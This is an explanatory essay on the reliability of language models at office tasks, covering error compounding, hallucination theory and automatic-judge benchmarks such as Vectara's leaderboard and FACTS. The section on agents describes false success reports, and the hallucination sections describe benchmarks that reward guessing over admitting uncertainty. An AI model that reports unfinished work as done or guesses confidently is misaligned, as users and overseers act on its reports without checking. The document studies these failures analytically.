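# How reliably AI systems summarise documents, update data and reason at work

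## What reliable means for everyday office work

A large language model, or "model", is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by predicting one piece after another. Many people first used these models as chatbots that answer questions, and now also use them for office work such as condensing a report, revising a contract, updating a customer's record or working out why sales fell last quarter. Little of this is intellectually hard for the people who normally do it, but it has to be right nearly every time because colleagues act on the result without redoing the work.

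### Two views of the same systems

In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat a human professional on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, its own test. Experienced people from 44 occupations supplied the tasks from their own work, and other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In the first round, in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic had the best score, 47.6%. The tasks come with full instructions, which real assignments often lack, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions. A win also shows only that an expert preferred a piece of work, which may still contain errors.

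OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* listed updating customer records and drafting summaries among the jobs the new model could take over. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which considers the kinds of evidence people use to judge one another's intelligence. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they conclude that the leading models have passed both a basic level, covering literacy and conversation, and a higher one, covering olympiad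 medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. They say that outside curated tests, current systems are still brittle, react to small changes in wording, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their output. Applied to office work, this implies that a system nobody can trust to summarise a report or update a table is still a long way from reasoning like a person.

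An AI model can evidently be excellent at mathematics but patchy at office work. OpenAI's Astra announcement includes a new bound on the gaps between prime numbers and a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. These results weaken part of the case made by sceptics, who played down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems. But in the same announcement, Astra scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI groups with its tests of professional work.

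The disagreement is also about definitions. OpenAI's definition concerns economic output, Chen and colleagues ask for the evidence we would accept for another person, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues want robust performance in unfamiliar conditions. A model could outperform most people at paid work and still get one in thirty customer records wrong.

### How a model writes a summary and how an agent changes a record

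To summarise a document, the software first breaks its text into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. It puts these and the user's instruction into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the context. They repeat this until the summary ends. Many current models write working notes before the answer, and these can include a comparison of the draft with the source, but the basic procedure has no step that checks each claim against the document. The document strongly influences the probabilities, so summaries usually follow it, but the same process can also produce a plausible figure that differs from the one in the document.

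When a long job fills the context, the software may replace earlier material with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details. Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text.

An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools. The software around it, called the harness, supplies those tools and runs the model's commands. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a customer's delivery address. The harness has already added a description of each tool to the context. The model writes a command in a fixed format, such as a search for the customer's name, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the context as text. If two customers share the name, the model has to choose between them. It then writes another command with a record number and the new address. The harness changes the database and returns a confirmation or an error message.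 Finally, the model tells the user that the address is up to date.

That closing message is generated text like everything before it. If the agent picked the wrong customer, or if the database rejected the change, the message may be a false success report, which is a statement that a task is done when it is not. Some agents also use an application's ordinary screens, with clicks and keystrokes. In a *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement for businesses, OpenAI describes this method and settings that can require a person's approval before a consequential action.

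### Capability, reliability and two kinds of error

Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated attempts, varied wording and many cases. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do on a good attempt. A demonstration in which an agent tidies up a messy customer list shows that the agent can do the task, but an employer who wants to run it on a new list every Monday needs to know how consistently it will do the task correctly.

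In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means it still succeeds when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its columns in a different order. Predictability means its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a person can tell which outputs to check. Safety, in their narrow sense, means its failures do little damage. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found only small improvements in reliability despite rapid gains in capability.

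For systems that act on outside records or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability (roughly, whether people can undo a failure) and governability (roughly, whether they can keep the system under control). Most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as a system that works alone.

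Errors also differ in kind. An annual report might say that revenue rose by 4% and that the auditor questioned the value of the company's stock. A summary that puts the rise at 6% contains a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that the source does not support. A summary that gives the correct figure and leaves out the auditor's doubts is faithful, because the report supports every statement in it, but the omission could mislead an investor. Agents make both kinds of error too. An agent may enter a wrong postcode, or update only two of a customer's three addresses.

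Omissions are harder to catch than errors. A reviewer can check the 6% against the report and see that it is wrong. To notice the missing auditor, the reviewer has to read the report or already know what is in it, and judge what this particular reader needed. For changes to files and records, the most demanding grade is a strict pass, which an agent earns only if it meets every requirement of the task and damages nothing else.

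### Errors over many steps

Most office tasks consist of many small steps, and an error in any one can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. Over 20 steps, a success rate of 95% per step gives a 36% chance of an error-free result, 99% gives 82%, and 99.9% gives 98%. By the same calculation, a summary with 20 statements, each with a 99% chance of being faithful to the source, has about an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

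Marcus, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, makes this point without the algebra, arguing that a task with many steps gives an unreliable system many chances to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue for optimism. If a model's accuracy per step is p, a task can have ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the chance of completing it without error falls to s. For a 50% chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate about 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Both arguments assume that errors are independent and never corrected, which Sinha and colleagues regard as a simplification.

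If a check catches a share c of the errors and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). This gives the following chances of an error-free result over 20 steps.

| Success per step | No check | Check catches 60% of errors | Check catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 67% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

A system that is right 95% of the time, with a check that catches nearly all its errors, leaves fewer errors than an unchecked system that is right 99% of the time. This assumes that the corrections introduce no new errors and that the check comes in time. Someone can fix a draft email before it is sent, but a refund paid to the wrong customer may be hard to recover.

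Checking also takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of the errors it prevents. An error rate that is tolerable in a list of newsletter subscribers can be intolerable in a payment file. Suppose that 2% of updated records contain an error and that a check costing £2 per record catches 90% of the errors. If each error costs £20 to put right later, the check saves an average of 36p per record, which is less than it costs. If each error sends £5,000 to the wrong account, the check saves an average of £90 per record.

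Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long this checking takes for the GDPval tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. They then considered someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the person needs for the task, and w the share of attempts that pass. They used the share of attempts that experts rated above the human's work as a stand-in for w.

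GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, worked about 90 times as fast as a person, but its w was only 39%. After review and rework, the whole procedure was just 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With the older GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the procedure was slower than using no model at all. Later models win far more often, which reduces the rework but not the reviewing. With each review still taking 109 minutes, the procedure could be at most 3.7 times as fast as a person, even if every attempt passed. The estimate also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes. Experts who graded GPT-5's losing attempts marked about 3% as catastrophic, which includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

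### How often people make the same errors

People make mistakes in this work too, and the best figures concern copying data. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. It found that 0.29% of values were wrong when one person keyed in the data, and 0.14% when two people entered the same data independently and a third resolved the differences. The pooled error rate was much higher, at 6.57%, when people read through medical records to pick out the facts a study needed, with results ranging from 0.7% to almost 28%.

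If the errors are independent, a person keying 20 values will get them all right about 94% of the time, and a person extracting 20 facts from medical records only about 26% of the time. Extraction is closer to summarising than keying is, because it involves reading, finding and interpreting. But it is only a stand-in, because people writing summaries and notes must also decide what to leave out. Garza and colleagues give no error rate for human-written summaries or notes.

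Raymond Panko of the University of Hawai‘i has reviewed much of the research on spreadsheet errors. According to Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, people make errors in roughly 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, the average error rate was 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of being affected by at least one error, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. Intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditors, found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in actual use. For most large spreadsheets to be free of errors, according to Panko (2008) in *Spreadsheet Errors*, the error rate would have to be close to one in ten thousand cells, which is far lower than people achieve.

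People are not good at finding mistakes either. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet, which corresponds to the middle column of the table above. Omissions are common and especially hard to detect. In one 1987 experiment, counting omissions raised the share of spreadsheets with errors from 44% to 63%.

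Occasional mistakes in a table don't rule out human-level reasoning, since most office workers make them too. Marcus responds to this point in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, by arguing that people invented computers to do large, tedious jobs reliably, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine that reliability with human adaptability instead of copying human slips. Ordinary software is more reliable than people on narrow tasks. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a program that extracted numbers from 100 lung-function reports gave fully reproducible results, while manual entry produced six errors in 1,100 values. But that program worked on a single type of structured text. Offices want language models for the letters, minutes and half-finished tables that no such program can process, where the realistic alternative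 is a person, with whatever checking that person's work normally gets.

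## Theoretical arguments about whether errors can be eliminated

A language model gives almost any sequence of words some probability, so it can always write something false. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make this point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and add that hallucinations will be rare if the model gives them a small probability. The useful question is therefore how low the error rate can go. Theorists have given three reasons to doubt that it can go low enough: training text may not settle every fact, small errors multiply over a long output, and a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes.

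### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The model in the proof learns from documents that contain no errors and at most one such fact each, and then writes text without a prompt. The proof assumes that the training data gives the model no way to identify which of the statements missing from it are true, and that the model is calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives statements a certain probability, they appear about that often in real text.

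Suppose the facts are people's birthdays, and 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about someone whose birthday appears there only once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in any further text will then be new to the model. To stay calibrated, the model has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and the model has no way of telling them apart, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In general:

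hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compare writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model can sort a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors by accepting every statement whose probability is above a threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, again less some corrections. A model cannot sort birthdays it has never seen, so a calibrated model that answers questions about them will often be wrong.

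Both results apply to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Developers then train them further, which can reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The bound also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in the training data. Most published articles are mentioned in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent their titles, although models became notorious for doing so.

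The definition of hallucination matters here. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the same framework, explains that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. It says that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia. Under this definition, even a correct statement about a company's unpublished accounts would count as a hallucination.

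Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, using a diagonal argument that constructs, for any given model, a question it gets wrong. This argument does not establish whether anyone will ever ask such a question, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that these errors can still be too rare to matter.

### When guessing pays

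Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away k points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

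Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on those nine therefore rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little influence. Their argument establishes that the incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes.

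If an agent copies data from invoices, and a wrong entry does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should leave blank any field it is less than 90% sure of. This works only if its confidence roughly matches how often it is right.

Tests of software package names show how declining to answer affects error rates. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was almost the same as the best from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, so errors of recall had not gone away. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but it declined 31.51% of the requests. When those refusals are included in the total, 2.15% of its responses contained an invented package, the lowest share of the five. The group included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of the strongest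 models of late 2026.

### Errors about a document in the context

Summarising is different because the document supplies the facts. A model cannot work out a birthday that never appeared in its training text, but it can find revenue growth of 4% in a report if it reads the report correctly. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" for why errors about a supplied document must occur. If a program can check each statement against the source, it can reject any summary that fails.

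The more general inequality from Kalai and colleagues does cover misreadings of the context, but it links them to weaknesses that a better model may not have. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it gave 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its working notes, correctly counts 1.

The incentive to guess also applies when a model works from documents. If a user asks for a profit figure that the report does not contain, a model that has learned to always give an answer may supply one. Checking against the source catches this only if the checker is accurate, and it does not catch omissions.

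### Errors that build up over a long output

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known advocate of the argument that errors compound. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that every new token could take the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside it falls exponentially with length. This is the p^n formula applied to single tokens. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 700-token answer, roughly a one-page summary, would be free of errors about once in 1,100 attempts.

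LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026) lists two more in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, and the model never recovers from an error. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether these assumptions hold for real systems.

A model that can recover from errors need not become steadily less reliable as its output grows. Suppose it goes wrong at 1% of steps and, once wrong, gets back on track at 20% of steps. Over any long output, it will be on track about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21). Miranda proposes testing whether a pattern of this kind fits real systems better than exponential decay, but reports no data. The value of recovery also depends on the task. A model that corrects a mistake in its working notes can still give the right final answer, but a false sentence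 left in a summary remains an error whatever the model does next.

The risk also varies from token to token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply to LeCun in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that grammar and the preceding words largely determine the rest. If 9% of the tokens in the 700-token answer had a 1% error rate and the others had none, the chance of an error-free answer would rise from 0.1% to 53%. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of risky tokens grows slowly with length or stops growing, but they offer only indirect evidence and no fitted data. This may be true of an essay with a single argument, but each extra row in a table of customer records adds another name and number to get right.

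Errors that depend on one another can also be worse than independent ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after a model makes a mistake, it predicts every later token from text that includes the mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. But without working notes, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors there were in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and making the models larger did not solve the problem.

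*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how earlier errors could raise the failure rate of later steps. The failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the rate at the first step and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 5%, the rate reaches 1.1% by step 50. These values are illustrative because the paper does not fit the formula to data.

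But Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in Qwen3 models that write working notes before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In their notes, the models worked out each turn without referring back to their previous answers. For models that write no notes, deleting the earlier history helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

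A harness can go further and correct errors at every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. For each move, their system made separate calls to a model, supplying only the information needed for that move, until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). If p is 99%, the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is 34% with a lead of three votes and 99% with a lead of four. The actual system, from a laboratory at the technology company Cognizant, made over a million moves without an error.

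Updating ten thousand records one at a time under the same short instruction is a similar job. But the method works only if someone has defined the steps in advance and the right answer is the most likely one at each step. If a column heading is misleading, the model may misread it the same way in every call, and the wrong answer will then win the vote.

### How much a model can compute before it answers

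In the 2024 interview, LeCun also objected that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy or hard. He has since left Meta and founded AMI, a company building a rival kind of AI. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he regards language models as useful but not as a route to real intelligence.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, examine how far writing out intermediate steps overcomes the limits of this design. If standard but unproven conjectures about computation hold, a transformer that answers without such steps cannot handle inputs of every length when the task is to track a status through an arbitrary series of changes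 or to tell whether a path connects two points in a network. Both tasks occur in office work. For example, finding out whether one company controls another through a chain of subsidiaries means looking for a path in a network.

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What an idealised transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Neither task for inputs of every length |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, but still not path-finding in a directed network |
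| About n | Track a status through any series of changes |
| About n² | Find paths in a directed network |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results show that suitable settings exist for a slightly modified transformer, but they do not show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that so many passes through a large model may take too much computation in practice. The negative results concern long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) notes that they leave the case of short inputs unclear, and proves that both tasks become possible if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input would require only a fixed number of extra layers.

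Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Hallucination Stations*, that models and agents must fail at any task above a certain complexity and cannot check each other's work on it. They estimate that a model performs about N²d operations on N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations. But a model that writes working notes makes a new pass for every token, so its total computation grows with the length of the notes. Sikka and Sikka say only that "intuitively" they don't believe this helps, because each pass has the same limit and the number of tokens available for notes is too small.

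Merrill and Sabharwal's proof contradicts the first reason whenever a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, as it can with matrix multiplication. The second reason concerns the amount of computation, which an agent can often avoid by writing a short program for the harness to run. Even for a single pass, the limit is high. If n is smaller than N, as Sikka and Sikka assume, n³ can exceed N²d only when n is larger than d, which is in the thousands for large models.

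Written steps make a large difference in experiments too. When Sinha and colleagues had models add numbers in one turn without working notes, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six at 80% accuracy. With notes, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. In theory a transformer could do these additions in parallel, so the failures do not demonstrate a fundamental limit.

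Reconciling two lists or tracing who owns a subsidiary is therefore well within what a model can compute if it writes out the steps or runs a program. A model may not be able to find the cheapest possible delivery schedule, but people and ordinary software face the same difficulty and usually settle for a good one. The theorems have little bearing on explaining why sales fell last quarter, where the hard part is deciding which facts matter and what is missing from the data.

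None of these results shows how often summaries misstate their source, what share of its errors a model notices and corrects, or how often it asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Those rates depend on the model, the harness and the documents, so researchers have to measure them.

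## Summaries scored automatically against their sources

To measure how often summaries misstate their sources, researchers need to check thousands of them, which is slow and expensive by hand. Most large tests therefore use an automatic judge, a model or program that grades another model's output.

The tester gives a model a document and asks for a summary based only on that document. An automated judge then checks whether the document supports every statement in the summary. Some judges are small programs trained for this task, and others are general-purpose language models given written instructions. Some grade the summary as a whole, while others split it into separate claims and check each one. The tester repeats this for every document and reports the share of summaries in which the judge found an unsupported statement.

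This method counts a summary with one wrong figure the same as one that is wrong throughout, and a longer summary has more chances to fail.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The software company Vectara has run a widely used leaderboard of this kind since 2023. It also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so high error rates are good for its business, and it advertises those tools at the end of the post that introduced the leaderboard's current version.

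The original test used about 1,000 short articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. Half had fewer than about 217 words and a quarter had 42 or fewer, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team mostly from Vectara. By August 2025, the best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, so close together that the test could no longer separate them well.

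In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts such as a technical manual for a processor. Vectara instructs the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original's length. Vectara's judge, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate, but Vectara reports them separately so that readers can see when a model's low rate may be due to declining the hard articles.

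Scores were much worse on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Scores worsened because Vectara had changed the test, not because the models had deteriorated. It had changed the articles and the instructions and moved from a public version of its judge to a commercial one, so the two sets of scores don't show how much each change contributed. The launch results are about a year old and don't cover models released since.

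### Whether reasoning models summarise less faithfully

Gemini 3 Pro is a reasoning model, meaning it writes working notes before it answers. Vectara reports that several other reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, also had rates above 10%. This is surprising because working notes greatly improved accuracy in the arithmetic experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

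The figures do not establish that the notes cause the errors. Vectara did not compare the same model with and without them, and the models with low rates differ from the others in size, age and developer. The closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models. V3.2 ranked near the top and R1 had a rate above 10%, but they are different versions trained at different times.

Vectara gives no explanation. Reasoning models may draw more conclusions from a text or add more background, which the instructions forbid even when the additions are true. A reader who welcomes correct background might not mind this. Reasoning models may also write longer summaries. Vectara records the average length for each model, but its post does not compare length with the error rate. Finally, the judge may wrongly flag their style of writing more often, which would not be a real difference in how the models summarise.

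Other tests show no consistent disadvantage for reasoning models. When Tamber and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge a range of models in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a reasoning model, had the fewest hallucinated responses. Results on Google's test are mixed.

### Google's FACTS benchmark

Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts AI competitions, introduced a set of four factuality tests called FACTS in December 2025. One of them, the grounding test, checks whether a long response stays within a supplied document. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), people wrote the test's requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, retail and law. The requests include questions and rewriting as well as summaries, but the writers avoided anything that needed mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge.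 Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some of the requests private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response. A response passes only if it properly addresses the request and makes only factual claims that the document supports. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the December 2025 paper, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Newer models did not always do better; GPT-5.1, for example, scored only 50.0%. Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning models o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%) did worse than GPT-4.1 (45.6%), which writes no working notes, but GPT-5 did much better than all three. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

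The judges rejected about a quarter of even the best model's responses to fairly simple requests, and about 30% of GPT-5's. The judges also make mistakes, so the models' actual failure rates may differ.

### How a judge's errors change the score

A judge can miss a flawed summary or flag a sound one. The rate it reports is:

reported rate = (true rate × share of flawed summaries caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of sound summaries wrongly flagged)

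Suppose 3% of a model's summaries are flawed, and the judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge flags on average 24 of the 30 flawed ones and 48.5 of the 970 sound ones. The reported rate is therefore 7.25%, more than twice the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged summaries are sound.

With the same judge, other true rates give these results:

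| True share of flawed summaries | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 3% | 7.25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

This judge overstates the error rates of good models and understates those of bad ones. If a developer cuts the true rate of flawed summaries from 3% to 1%, a drop of two thirds, the reported rate will fall by only about a fifth.

A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can reverse the formula to recover the true rate: (7.25% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 3%. But those error rates may differ between models. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of a second model's sound summaries, perhaps because that model paraphrases more freely, its reported rate will be 12.1%. The second model would then rank far behind the first, even though its true rate is also 3%.

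The lowest score on Vectara's new leaderboard is the 3.3% reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That figure includes sound summaries the judge flagged by mistake, so the judge cannot have flagged much more than 3.3% of that model's sound summaries. It may have flagged a larger share of other models' sound summaries.

### How well judges agree with people

FaithBench, a dataset from 2025, compared automatic judges with human annotators on difficult cases. It contains 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose articles whose summaries existing judges often disagreed about. Annotators marked each passage that the article did not support as unwanted, as benign if general knowledge supported it, or as questionable if they could not decide.

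Tamber and colleagues tested a range of judges on FaithBench and three other datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so random guessing scores 50%. No judge averaged more than 77.4% across the four datasets. On FaithBench alone, the best result was 68.8%, and the public version of Vectara's own judge scored 52.6% when it graded whole summaries. Vectara's judge was at a disadvantage because it was one of the judges used to choose the difficult articles. Splitting the summaries into claims raised its score to 66.7%, but larger models did not gain in the same way.

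The same researchers then built FaithJudge, which shows a language model how people have marked other summaries of the same article. For each FaithBench summary tested, they gave the judge the nine other summaries of that article, with the annotators' labels and the passages they had marked. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones (13%). It was much less consistent on the 84 summaries that the annotators had labelled benign, flagging 34 and passing 50.

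FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human annotations. Of the 45 pairs these models form, Vectara's original leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the annotations, while FaithJudge reversed six. Some disagreement would be likely even with a perfect judge, because FaithBench uses a small and unusual selection of the leaderboard's articles.

An error rate of 13% on sound summaries would be far too high for measuring good models. If 3% of a model's summaries were flawed, FaithJudge would flag about 15%. It should do better on ordinary articles than on ones chosen for their difficulty. However, people must first annotate several summaries of each article, so FaithJudge is suitable for a fixed benchmark but not for checking summaries of new reports at work.

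Cheng and colleagues checked the newer judges in FACTS against human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that the raters considered 252 of the responses grounded in the document and 68 not grounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

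Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 76% of the responses and GPT-5 on 72%. A program that accepted every response would have agreed with them on 79% but caught no errors.

These error rates make the FACTS scores hard to interpret. On average, the two judges rejected 22% of the responses that people considered grounded. If they did the same to every model, a model that never made an unsupported statement would score about 78%, barely above GPT-5.2's 76.17%. Many of the best models' failures may therefore be the judges' mistakes. But the judges' error rates probably vary between models. On average, they rejected only 58% of the ungrounded responses, so if their error rates were constant, even a model whose responses were all ungrounded would fail on only about 58% of the requests. Yet o4-mini failed on 71%, which constant error rates could explain only if many of its responses failed for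 not addressing the request.

Judges might also favour their own output, so FACTS uses one from Google and one from OpenAI. These companies also make the four models with the highest grounding scores in the December paper, so using both judges does not rule out an advantage over other developers. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of favouritism in a small comparison, where Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself just behind o3-mini-high, which ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

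*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with those of an annotator, who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. The verdicts of Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and those of the small Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%. Even a 10% error rate matters when one flagged sentence fails the whole summary. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences, and its errors are independent, a flawless summary of five sentences has a 41% chance of failing.

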